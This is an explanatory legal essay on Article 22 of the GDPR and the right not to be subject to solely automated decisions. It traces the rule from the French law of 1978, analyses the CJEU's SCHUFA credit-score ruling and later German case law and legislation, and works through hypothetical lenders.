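# The right to a human decision under Article 22 of the GDPR

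## What Article 22 says and where it came from

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious consequences for them. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, and it has applied to companies and public bodies since 25 May 2018. Three exceptions allow a machine to make such decisions alone, but the person affected can normally ask for a human to review the case.

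Suppose a woman applies for a loan online by entering her income, address, job and debts. A few seconds later the lender refuses, and nobody at the company has looked at the form. The GDPR calls her the data subject, the person whose data is processed. The lender is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and must comply with the regulation. Its software estimated how likely she is to repay by comparing her details with those of earlier borrowers. That is profiling: automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness, health, performance at work or movements. The refusal is a solely automated decision because no human took a meaningful part in it. It also has the legal or similarly significant effect that Article 22 requires ("significant effect" for short).

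Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples of decisions that a person should be able to avoid: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human intervention. Recitals are the numbered explanations that come before the articles in an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. This limits the effect of recital 71, which is more generous to the data subject than Article 22 on several points.

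### The right and its three conditions

Article 22(1) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this right applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. This reading binds national courts. In *Minding the machine*, an analysis of the provision that preceded Article 22, Bygrave (2000) compared the right to a house of cards because it falls if any one condition fails.

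The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice reads the word broadly, as covering many kinds of act that may affect a person. Bygrave had reached a similar view of the older provision, arguing that an organisation cannot escape it by calling its software's output a plan or a piece of advice. The output must have some binding effect on whoever makes the decision, meaning they are likely to act on it.

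The word "solely" is harder to interpret. On a very strict reading, no decision would ever qualify, because humans write the programs. Bygrave rejected that reading because it would leave the rule with no practical effect, and proposed instead that a decision is solely automated when no person exercises any real influence on its outcome. Under this reading, a decision signed by a clerk would still be solely automated if neither the clerk nor anyone else had actively assessed the computer's result first. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, gave French lawmakers similar advice in 2014. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, it recommended confirming that human intervention in a decision must be real and not just formal. The Article 29 Working Party, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, set out a fuller test in its *Guidelines on Automated individual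 decision-making and Profiling* (2017).

A legal effect is one that changes a person's rights or duties, such as the withdrawal of a welfare benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. Bygrave argued that it need not be economic, and that it can consist of nothing happening, as when an employer gives applicants a psychometric test and offers none of them a job. Sending a brochure to people picked by a computer is too trivial to count, but showing some visitors to a website higher prices than others might count. Bygrave also thought that the insult of being judged by a machine could sometimes be a significant effect in itself, for instance where the person had no reason to expect it. If this were the general rule, the third condition would exclude very little, since every solely automated decision would come close to meeting it.

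### Exceptions, safeguards and sensitive data

Paragraph 2 makes three exceptions. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract between the person and the controller, if it is authorised by an EU or national law that also lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gives an online loan application as an example of the contract exception and tax evasion rules as an example of the legal one. It interprets "necessary" to mean that the controller has no other way of reaching the same goal. The loan example is hard to reconcile with this test, because a lender could employ people to read applications.

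The GDPR's general requirements still apply when a decision falls under one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice pointed out that any processing of personal data must respect the regulation's basic principles, including fairness, accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary, and must have one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6. A national law that authorises automated decisions cannot override those requirements.

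Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on the contract or consent exception must give the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover the legal exception, for which the authorising law has to provide its own safeguards, but the Court of Justice held that such a law must include the same three rights. The Court also relied on recital 71 to require sound mathematical or statistical procedures, measures to correct inaccurate data and keep errors down, and protection against discriminatory effects.

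According to the recital, automated decisions of this kind should also not concern a child, and the person should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. Article 22 itself includes neither point. Lawyers argued for years over whether the omission of explanations from the article meant there was no right to one, until the Court of Justice dealt with the issue under the right of access in Article 15.

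Paragraph 4 restricts solely automated decisions based on what the GDPR calls special categories of data. These include data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, health data, data about sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. Even where one of the three exceptions applies, a decision may be based on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to their use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must also be in place. A lender that relies on the contract exception therefore cannot feed an applicant's medical history into its software on that basis alone.

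### Human involvement before a decision, human intervention after it

The legal effect of human involvement depends on when it happens. Meaningful human involvement means that somebody has a substantial part in making the decision before it takes effect, so Article 22 does not apply. Human intervention on request is a safeguard within Article 22 for solely automated decisions that one of the exceptions permits. After such a decision, the person affected can ask somebody at the controller to review the case.

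Official texts use "human intervention" both for what is missing from an automated decision and for what a person can request after one, which makes the two easy to confuse. Recital 71 uses the term in the first sense when software rejects a job applicant, and in the second a few lines later when it describes what the applicant can ask for. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* also uses both senses, describing processing as automated if it happens without human intervention and listing the right to obtain human intervention among the safeguards. If a controller's complaints desk opens a file only after a refusal has gone out, the refusal was still automated, and the desk is at best the safeguard that paragraph 3 requires.

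A case can be sorted in six steps.

1. Is there a decision about a person, on which the controller is likely to act? If not, Article 22 does not apply.
2. Did a human take a meaningful part in making it before it took effect? If so, the case leaves Article 22 at this point, though the rest of the GDPR continues to apply.
3. Does the decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person? If not, the case leaves Article 22 here.
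4. Does the contract, legal or consent exception cover it? If none does, the person has the right not to be subject to the decision.
5. Does the decision rest on special categories of data? If so, it also needs explicit consent to the use of those data, or a law that serves a substantial public interest.
6. Are the safeguards in place, including human intervention on request? If they are, the controller may take the decision by machine, and the person may contest it.

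The woman whose loan application failed passes the first three steps easily. At the fourth, the lender will probably argue that instant automated checks are necessary for the contract. If that argument succeeds and the software used no sensitive data, she can ask for an employee to reconsider, tell that employee what the form left out, and dispute the result, but she isn't guaranteed a different answer. Bygrave made the same point about the older provision, under which a successful objection obliged the controller to review its criteria critically but not to change them.

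Now suppose that an employee opens her file before any answer goes out, compares the software's estimate with her payslips, has the authority to lend anyway, and refuses. The case stops at the second step. She may be no better off, since the answer is the same, and Article 22 no longer entitles her to a further human review, a hearing or a chance to contest the refusal. A controller can therefore avoid all the duties in the article by adding a person to the process, and the cheapest way to do that is to hire someone who approves what the screen shows. Much of the practical value of Article 22 depends on how much that person has to do.

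### Enforcement

Every EU country has at least one independent data protection authority that enforces the GDPR, such as the AP in the Netherlands, the CNIL in France and the Garante in Italy. These authorities agree on common guidance in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Article 29 Working Party in 2018. A person who believes that a controller has breached Article 22 can complain to an authority free of charge, or take the controller to court directly and claim compensation for any damage. If the authority rejects the complaint, the person can challenge the rejection in court. The Court of Justice has confirmed that judges must review the rejection in full, not just check whether the authority dealt with the complaint. The process can be slow. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the person complained in October 2018 and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, after which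 the case still had to go back to the German court that had referred it.

Under Article 83(5) of the GDPR, a controller that infringes data subjects' rights, including those under Article 22, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the preceding year, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €80 million. Authorities set the actual amount according to the gravity and duration of the infringement, among other factors. Each member state decides whether, and how far, authorities may fine its public bodies, so the threat of a fine may be weaker for a tax office than for a lender.

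### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The idea began in France, long before the GDPR. In early 1974 the French press reacted strongly to SAFARI, a government project that would have used a single identification number across all public registers. The prime minister forbade new connections between files without his permission, and a decree of November 1974 gave a commission six months to propose protections for private life and liberties. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few actual infringements but still wanted legislation, because computing was only beginning and most of the necessary measures would take effect slowly. Part of the report's chapter on computing and democracy dealt with the public's ability to dispute the "truths" that come out of computers.

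The law that followed created the CNIL and contains the ancestor of Article 22. Its final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became the law of 6 January 1978. Article 1 declares that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. Article 2 distinguishes between court decisions and other decisions, which EU law later stopped doing. No court decision that involves an assessment of human conduct may rest on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions may not rest solely on such processing. A French judge therefore could not base a judgment on a computer profile even after careful deliberation, whereas an official or a bank could use one if they also considered something else. Article 3 gives people the right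 to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when its results are invoked against them.

A French Sénat document from the 1977–78 session describes the worry that a person would be known only through a mass of scattered data, and that a computer alone would form a stereotyped image that didn't match the real person. After France legislated in October 2016 to publish court decisions as open data, a ministerial answer in the Assemblée nationale cited the stricter rule for courts as still part of the amended 1978 law.

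Bygrave found that very few countries copied the French provisions before 1995, among them Portugal in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The rule spread because the European Commission put a version of it into its proposals for a Data Protection Directive, though the Commission's reasons changed between drafts. In 1990 it stressed that large institutions held extensive profiles of individuals, who would lose the capacity to influence decisions about themselves if those decisions rested only on their "data shadow". In 1992 it stressed that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, which has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

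The 1992 reason fits the rule badly, because it describes a human who defers to the computer, while the rule covers only decisions in which no human takes a real part. The two can be reconciled if "solely" also covers decisions in which a human merely defers, which is how Bygrave read it and how the Commission seems to have meant it. The Commission thought data processing could aid a decision but could not settle it alone. It said a lender could grant credit on an automatic score alone, but after a negative score the lender had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying a final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

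Bygrave saw a concern for human dignity behind both reasons, a fear that the record of a person would take the place of the person. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) also examines the role of dignity in European rules on automated decisions. Concern for dignity explains why Article 22 makes no exception for accurate systems. If the only problem with machines were their mistakes, a sufficiently accurate credit model would need no human.

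Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, adopted in 1995, required member states to grant everyone a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects. It also required that the processing be intended to evaluate "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or conduct, a condition missing from the Court's list for Article 22. Bygrave concluded that this wording excludes a cash machine's refusal to pay out because the account is empty, but covers a refusal based on automated analysis of the customer's payment history. Recital 71 of the GDPR still describes the decisions as evaluating personal aspects, so a controller whose software only does simple arithmetic has some room to argue that Article 22 does not cover its decisions.

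The directive also added exceptions that Article 2 of the French law lacked. It allowed automated decisions in the course of a contract if the person's request had been granted or suitable measures protected their interests. It also allowed automated decisions under a law with safeguards. Its one example of a suitable measure was an arrangement for people to give their point of view, which Bygrave presumed had to happen before any final decision. The GDPR moved the emphasis to after the decision, because people can use its right to contest a decision only once one has been made.

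In 2016 the EU both widened the exceptions and strengthened the safeguards. Explicit consent became a ground for automated decisions, although the Commission had rejected a consent exception in 1992 because a job-seeker and an employer do not deal on equal terms. In return, the EU added express rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome, as well as the limit on using sensitive data. According to a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, attempts during the negotiations to restrict all profiling, whatever its effect, failed. An altered form of the French opening line survived in recital 4 of the GDPR, which says that the processing of personal data should be "designed to serve mankind" (Future of Privacy Forum, 2022).

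The GDPR inherited an ambiguity from the directive. A right not to be subject to a decision could be a prohibition that binds the controller from the start, or a right that applies only when someone invokes it. The directive let member states choose, and Bygrave found that Norway let individuals object while Belgium prohibited the decisions outright. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so it can have only one meaning, but it kept the same wording, and Bird & Bird told clients that it could be read either way.

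The refused applicant's position depends on whether Article 22 is a right she must invoke or a prohibition. If she must invoke it, the lender may automate every refusal and deal only with the few people who know enough to object. If it is a prohibition, the lender needs an exception before it switches the system on, and an authority can step in without waiting for her to act. The words "shall have the right" support the first reading. The exceptions support the second, because a controller that was free to automate until someone objected would hardly need an exception for people who had explicitly consented. The Court of Justice did not address the point until *OQ v Land Hessen*, a dispute over a German credit score.

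## SCHUFA: when a credit score is itself a decision

In July 2018 OQ, as the courts call her, applied to the German bank TeamBank for a €5,000 loan under its EasyCredit brand. The bank asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, for a score and then turned her down. SCHUFA is a private company that sells banks and other businesses estimates of how likely people are to pay, but it does not lend money itself. It holds data on more than 68 million people, according to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026). To make an estimate, it assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group has.

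OQ's score was 85.96%, meaning that about 86 in 100 people in a group like hers could be expected to pay. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments by her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade-press account of a later ruling in the case. TeamBank nevertheless classed the score as "significantly increased to high risk". The score came from a scorecard made specially for EasyCredit, which attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans do.

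She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it treated the factors behind the score and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In June 2020, the data protection commissioner of Hesse, the German state that supervises SCHUFA, declined to order the company to do more. OQ then took the commissioner to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which is why the case is named after the state rather than the company.

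If SCHUFA was right, Article 22 could apply only to the bank. The Wiesbaden court doubted this because it found that the score normally determines whether a lender offers a contract and on what terms. In October 2021 it asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is already a solely automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA replied that the question was hypothetical, since it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the disputed score, but the Court of Justice still answered the question.

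### How the Court reasoned

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn, starting with whether there was a "decision". Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the Court held that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.

The Court dealt with the word "solely" in a single paragraph. Everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described the process as automated. Because the Court treated the score itself as the decision, it only had to consider how SCHUFA calculated the score, and what the bank's staff did afterwards was irrelevant to this condition. Noguera (2024) writes in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan, and that companies had generally assumed a human final step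 of this kind kept Article 22 from applying. The Court did not mention the employee, so its judgment gives no test for how much a human reviewer must do, even though it makes the reviewer much less useful as a defence for the credit agency.

The Court of Justice considered the bank's conduct under the third condition, significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refuses a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice does not investigate facts in references of this kind, and it accepted the finding. It concluded that the score "plays a determining role" in whether the bank grants credit, and that producing the score was itself a decision with at least a significant effect.

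Nathan Genicot points out in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that the Court seems to have swapped two of the conditions. Whether a score determines the outcome of an application sounds like a test of whether the score is a decision, but the Court treated it as a question of the score's effect. The swap doesn't change the result in OQ's case, but it makes the argument depend mostly on the lender's conduct, specifically its reliance on the score.

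The Court of Justice then considered the rule's purpose. If a score were only a preparatory step, a credit agency could significantly affect people's lives without having to qualify for an exception or provide any of the safeguards. OQ would be unable to use her right of access to make SCHUFA explain the logic of the score, because SCHUFA would have made no automated decision. The bank might have made one, but it could not explain the score either, since a lender generally does not know how the agency calculated it. The Court called this a gap in legal protection and saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

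The Court therefore held that automatically producing a credit score is itself automated individual decision-making where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The Court took the phrase "draws strongly" from the Wiesbaden court's question and did not define it. The wording also covers good scores, because a lender can draw on a score to grant a loan.

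### A prohibition in principle

The judgment also ended the dispute over whether Article 22 is a right that people must exercise or a prohibition that binds the controller from the start. The Court of Justice held that paragraph 1 "lays down a prohibition in principle" and that nobody has to invoke an infringement individually. It gave little argument for this, citing the Advocate General, the adviser who gives the Court an opinion before it rules, and observing that paragraph 2 lists the only cases in which a solely automated decision is authorised. It did not discuss the words "shall have the right", which are the best evidence that Article 22 is a right people must exercise.

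The Court relied on this point, although it does not appear in the formal answer at the end of the judgment. It said that producing a score like OQ's is prohibited unless an exception applies, and that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would breach the prohibition automatically. That would make no sense if the breach began only when somebody objected.

The lender in the online loan example therefore needs an exception even if the woman it refused never complains. The consequences were larger for SCHUFA, which handles about 320,000 credit inquiries a day, according to PPC Land. It now needed an exception for each score that a lender relied on heavily, whether or not the person scored knew about Article 22.

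### The standard applied to an invented lender

A hypothetical bank illustrates what the phrase "draws strongly" determines. The bank buys a score for each of 1,000 loan applicants and grants loans to the 800 who score above its cut-off. It refers the 200 below the cut-off to clerks with a recommendation to refuse, which the clerks may reverse.

Suppose the clerks reverse 2 of the 200 refusals. A low score then leads to refusal 99% of the time, which is "almost all cases" on any reading. Under the judgment, the credit agency therefore makes a solely automated decision whenever it produces a score for this bank, even though the clerks can reverse a refusal. The agency needs an exception under Article 22(2), and it must give applicants the information required for automated decisions.

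It is less clear whether the bank's refusals are also solely automated decisions, because the Court did not rule on this. It only remarked that even if they were, the lender could not explain the score. If the clerks approve whatever the screen shows, nobody exercises the real influence that Bygrave's test requires, and the 198 refusals are automated too. The low number of reversals does not prove this, since clerks who read every payslip might still agree with an accurate score 198 times out of 200. To settle the question, one would have to know what the clerks looked at, how long they took and whether they could have decided otherwise.

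Now suppose the clerks reverse 60 refusals. A low score then leads to refusal 70% of the time, and the judgment no longer settles the question, even for the agency. The agency would argue that a score clerks override this often does not play a determining role. An applicant could reply that the bank still draws strongly on the score, since everyone above the cut-off got a loan and most people below it did not. Both could quote the judgment, because "almost all cases" described the evidence about lending in OQ's case, and the Court did not say that a lower proportion would be insufficient.

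The rate at which the bank follows the score also depends on which applicants are counted. Across all 1,000, the bank follows the score 99.8% of the time in the first version and 94% in the second. The 60 reversals in the second version affect only 6% of all applicants, but 30% of the 200 low scorers. The low scorers are the relevant group because the Court's finding concerned what happens after an insufficient score.

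Even the 70% figure can mislead, because it averages over different groups of applicants. Suppose 80 of the 200 applicants are existing customers of the bank and all 60 reversals are among them. The clerks have then refused all 120 new customers. For them the score is as decisive as in the first version, although the bank can truthfully report that its staff overturn 30% of refusals. The court didn't say whether to measure reliance for the lender as a whole, for a type of customer or for the individual applicant. OQ asked about her own score, which is a reason to prefer the narrower measures.

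### Objections and replies

Most criticism of the judgment concerns this threshold. *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, by the EU policy think tank cep, pointed out that the Court left open when a score stops being decisive and how to prove that. *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, by the Bird & Bird lawyers Boardman and Lölfing, went further and called the factual premise questionable. In their experience, credit agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors other than the score. They expected the judgment to cause a lot of uncertainty, and thought regulators were overstating its scope by applying it to automated decision tools in general.

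The point about contracts is weaker than it looks, because the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what lenders did, whatever the agency's contracts told them to do. Even a bank that considers income, debts and employment in every case can refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The complaint about uncertainty is better founded, as the 60 reversals show. The Court set no numerical threshold that would tell a company whether Article 22 applies to it.

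Another objection is that the standard makes SCHUFA answerable for how its customers use its scores. The agency performs the same calculation for a bank that refuses every low scorer as for a bank that treats the score as one fact among many, but it has made a decision only in the first case. Genicot found this hard to apply in practice. The GDPR requires a controller to tell people about automated decisions when it obtains their data or soon afterwards, before it can know how a future buyer will use the score. Landlords, employers and insurers may use credit scores too, and the same difficulty arises wherever one organisation, private or public, acts on a profile made by another.

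Genicot suggested treating every credit agency score as a decision. He pointed to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a score and the main factors that lowered it, whatever the score is used for. This would remove the uncertainty, but it doesn't fit Article 22 well, because a score that no lender consults has no significant effect on anyone. The Court also limited its answer to circumstances like those in the case.

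The Court's reply to the objection is that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because somebody has to be able to explain the score and only the agency can. This argument has limits, and Boardman and Lölfing saw room to distinguish cases in which no such gap exists. For instance, a bank that builds its own scoring model knows the logic and makes the lending decision, so an applicant has only one company to deal with. A credit agency also has more control than the objection implies, since it chooses its customers, charges them for each score, and could require them to report how many low scorers they accept.

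Two Bavarian regional courts have disagreed about who bears the burden when it is unclear how heavily a recipient relied on a score. In *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025), decided in January, LG Nürnberg-Fürth held that merely producing a score and passing it on is not an automated decision. The court required a case-by-case finding that the recipient relied exclusively or decisively on the score, without bringing in further information. Three months later, in its *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), LG Bayreuth presumed that a customer who pays for a score relies heavily on it, and left it to the agency to prove otherwise.

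In the example of the invented bank with 60 reversals, the applicant would probably lose in Nuremberg because the clerks considered other information. In Bayreuth, the agency would have to obtain the bank's records and show that the score did not dominate. The Bayreuth approach is more practical because an applicant cannot find out how often a bank overrides its scores. The Nuremberg test is also hard to reconcile with the approach of the Court of Justice, which asked how strongly the lender relied on the score and did not require the score to be the lender's only consideration.

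### Section 31 and the second Wiesbaden ruling

Once the score counted as a decision, SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court considered only the exception for national laws, and the only law that might qualify was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. That section allowed a business to use a score to decide on a contract if the data behind the score were demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and were not only addresses. It also restricted which unpaid debts could count. For example, a debt that no court had confirmed could generally count only if the debtor had not disputed the debt and had received two written reminders and a warning that a credit agency might take it into account.

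The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this was enough. Section 31 regulated the use of a score but not its production, which the Court of Justice had now classed as a decision. It also included none of the three rights that a law authorising automated decisions must give people.

The Court of Justice also limited what national law can do. A private company's legal ground for scoring people will usually be consent, a contract, or its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the person's. Member states may not add their own rules to these grounds or fix the result of the weighing in advance. Germany therefore had to write a law detailed enough to protect people without deciding the balance for every case. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to assess section 31.

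The Wiesbaden court ruled on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after OQ's complaint, and found for her on the right of access. According to a summary of the court's press release by IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, abstract information was not enough, SCHUFA had to improve its answer to OQ, and the commissioner had to take action against the company but could choose how. What such an explanation must contain depends on the Court of Justice's February 2025 judgment in an Austrian case.

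The ruling also bears on the "draws strongly" standard. TeamBank confirmed that it requested the special SCHUFA score for every application, but argued that the score was only one factor alongside income, debts and its own data. According to PPC Land, the court applied Article 22 anyway. It inferred that a lender gives a score substantial weight if it has a scorecard built for one product because standard scores predict too poorly there. A count of how many low scorers got loans would be better evidence, but the ruling does show that a lender cannot escape the standard merely by listing other factors it considered.

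The court allowed an appeal, including one directly to the Federal Administrative Court. In the *Vierundfünfzigster Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2025), the Hesse commissioner (HBDI) called the ruling a further step in the proceedings but not the final one. Complaints about credit agencies rose from 503 to 1,613 in a year, according to the same report.

SCHUFA had meanwhile changed its product. Blasek (2025), in a conference presentation, counted more than 250 criteria behind its six industry scores, and quoted a description of over 100 of them as hard to explain in some cases. In April 2025 the company announced a replacement with twelve criteria, each worth a published number of points, so that people could work out their own scores. It introduced the new score on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA says its transparency programme began in 2022, before the judgment, so the Court may have sped up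 the change without causing it. The announcement also counted against SCHUFA in the Wiesbaden court, where the judges saw no plausible reason to keep the workings of the old score secret when the company had promised to publish those of the new one. Although people can calculate the new score themselves, it is still automated, and like the old one it needs an exception under Article 22 if lenders draw strongly on it.

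### The new German law on scoring

The German government proposed replacing section 31 soon after the judgment. A 2024 Bundestag bill contained a new section 37a but lapsed when the parliamentary term ended. The governing parties revived the section in 2026 by adding it to an act on consumer credit. The Bundestag passed the act on 17 April, according to the Bayerischer Landtag's *§ 37a Bundesdatenschutzgesetz* (2026), and the Bundesgesetzblatt published it on 18 May as the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). The legal affairs committee had chosen 20 November 2026 as the date for section 37a to take effect, to give companies time to adapt their scoring.

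The Bundestag committee report *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) contains the text of Section 37a and the official reasons for it. The section is explicitly an exception to Article 22 and covers both producing and using a score, which deals with the Wiesbaden court's first doubt. The committee stressed that the section is not a ground for processing personal data. A credit agency must still find that ground in Article 6, so the legislature leaves the weighing of interests to the agency and, if someone complains, to the authorities and courts.

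In return, the section bars agencies and lenders from basing a score on the special categories of data, or on a person's age, sex, name, address, social network data or bank account payments. It also bars them from scoring children. Section 31 let an agency use addresses as long as it also used other data, and the committee thought this rule discriminatory and easy to get around.

Whoever produces a score must disclose, on request, the data and criteria behind it, the weighting of the most influential ones, how much the score means, and who received it. The producer must keep the necessary records for a year. These duties apply however a bank later uses the score. That answers much of Genicot's objection for Germany, but it may raise the problem the Wiesbaden court described in 2021, that Germany's power to regulate a score is doubtful when a lender gives it little weight and Article 22 does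 not apply. CRIF, a rival credit agency, had already argued in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024) that parts of the earlier draft were contrary to EU law.

Finally, a person may contest a decision based on a score, express their point of view and obtain a decision by a human. This wording is stronger than the GDPR's "human intervention", although the committee described it as the same minimum. Each controller is responsible only for its own decisions. Someone in OQ's position can challenge the score at SCHUFA and the refusal at the bank, but a successful challenge to the score does not oblige the bank to lend.

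The committee's cost estimate suggests that it had a brief human review in mind. It assumed that people make 8 million requests a year to credit agencies about their data, that 5% of them receive an unfavourable answer, and that 5% of those contest it, which gives 20,000 challenges a year. It allowed 15 minutes for each, including the time to fetch the data and write a reply. At €34 an hour, that comes to €170,000 a year for an industry of about a dozen companies. A clerk could correct a wrong entry in 15 minutes, but probably could not reassess a person's creditworthiness from the beginning.

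Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, welcomed the aim of the new section 37a but said the draft failed to create legal certainty. It objected in particular to the ban on address data, which had no exceptions. In the committee, the Greens welcomed the section as overdue, while the opposition AfD predicted that it would have little effect. The AfD argued that the section keeps the consent exception, so borrowers who want better terms will agree to the use of the forbidden data. The text does not clearly settle whether they can. Its second paragraph bans those data from every score of the kind it covers, which suggests that consent cannot permit their use, but its first paragraph preserves the contract and consent exceptions alongside the new one.

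## Automated refusals of credit: the contract and consent exceptions

A lender that wants software to refuse applicants without human involvement needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2). German lenders can now cite section 37a. Where no such national law exists, a lender must show that the automated decision is necessary for the contract or that the applicant explicitly consented to it.

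Some companies argue that they need no exception, because a refusal does the applicant little harm. The higher regional court in Nuremberg accepted a version of this argument in June 2025, according to *Automated credit advice* (2026), a legal study by iff, a Hamburg institute for financial services. A man claimed that an automated credit score had kept him from subscribing to the Deutschland-Ticket, a public transport pass, and from opening an account with an online shop. The court found no significant effect, since he could prepay for the ticket or buy it from a company that didn't check scores, and online shops usually accept other forms of payment.

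A bank could make the same argument by saying that a refused applicant can borrow from other banks. iff thinks this would fail, because recital 71's example of a refused online credit application makes no exception for people who can borrow elsewhere. That seems right for a loan, but less clearly so for a €40 purchase on account, which the buyer can pay for immediately instead.

### What "necessary" means

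The leading judgment on when processing is necessary for a contract is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023. Meta, which owns Facebook, argued that its contract with users justified combining their Facebook data with data from other websites and apps. The Court of Justice held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable for a purpose that is integral to what the contract promises the user. The company must show that it could not otherwise deliver the main subject matter of the contract, and that it has no workable, less intrusive alternative. It is irrelevant that the contract mentions the processing or that the processing is useful. The Court doubted that personalised content was necessary, even if users may find it useful, because Meta could offer a social network without it.

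The EDPB had taken a similar position in its 2019 guidelines on online services. As iff notes, it did not consider processing necessary when it was merely useful for a company's business model.

The judgment and the guidelines both interpret the contract ground in Article 6, under which a lender must show that it needs the applicant's data. This is easy to show, because EU law obliges lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay. Article 22 has a similarly worded contract exception, but it requires the lender to show that it needs to decide without a person. The duty to assess borrowers does not make that necessary, since an employee can carry out the assessment.

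Lenders therefore argue from volume, speed and consistency, and the argument from volume has some official support. The Article 29 Working Party accepted in its 2017 guidelines that the quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical, and gave the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of job applications. iff applies this reasoning to banks that process thousands of loan applications a day, where a full human review of each could cause delays, higher costs and inconsistent results. It adds that the lender must still prove that no equally effective but less intrusive method exists. It also reports that some legal scholars think the contract exception cannot cover credit scoring at all, because scoring is efficient but not indispensable.

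The volume argument is weaker for refusals than for applications as a whole. Suppose a lender receives 5,000 applications a day and its software would refuse 1,000 of them. At the Bundestag committee's rate of 15 minutes a case and €34 an hour, reading every application would take 1,250 hours a day, or about 156 full-time employees, and cost €42,500. Reading only the 1,000 likely refusals would take about 31 employees and cost €8,500, or €1.70 for each application received. A lender could hardly claim that this cost makes human review impossible. Reviewing only the likely refusals also resembles the arrangement the European Commission described in 1992. The automatic approvals would still need an exception, though few people would complain about them.

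The need for speed justifies automated decisions better for some products than for others. A card issuer has to accept or block a payment while the customer is standing at the till, and no employee could do that. An online shopper who wants to pay for a sofa in instalments also expects an answer within seconds. But a person who borrows €5,000 over five years can usually wait a day or two. Advertising an instant decision does not make it indispensable, because any company could then satisfy the test by describing its product as automated.

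Two employees may well treat the same applicant differently. Experts told iff in interviews that the quality of credit advice currently depends on the individual adviser. But a lender can keep much of the consistency of automated decisions by having software apply its rules to everyone and letting employees change a refusal only for recorded reasons.

If courts apply the *Meta* test to Article 22, lenders will struggle to justify automatic refusals of ordinary loans under the contract exception. The Working Party's guidelines are more generous to lenders, but they don't bind courts. Lenders can argue that *Meta* was about advertising and personalised content and that Article 22 needs its own test. The Commission has since proposed loosening the requirement that the decision be "necessary".

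### Consent from people who need the money

A lender that doubts it can prove necessity may prefer to ask for consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and Article 22 adds that it must be explicit. An applicant could give explicit consent by ticking a box beside a statement that software alone will decide, but accepting the lender's general terms would not be enough. The lender must be able to prove the consent, and the applicant may withdraw it at any time. Withdrawal does not undo an earlier refusal, but if a card issuer relies on consent to cut credit limits automatically, a cardholder could withdraw it to prevent future automated cuts.

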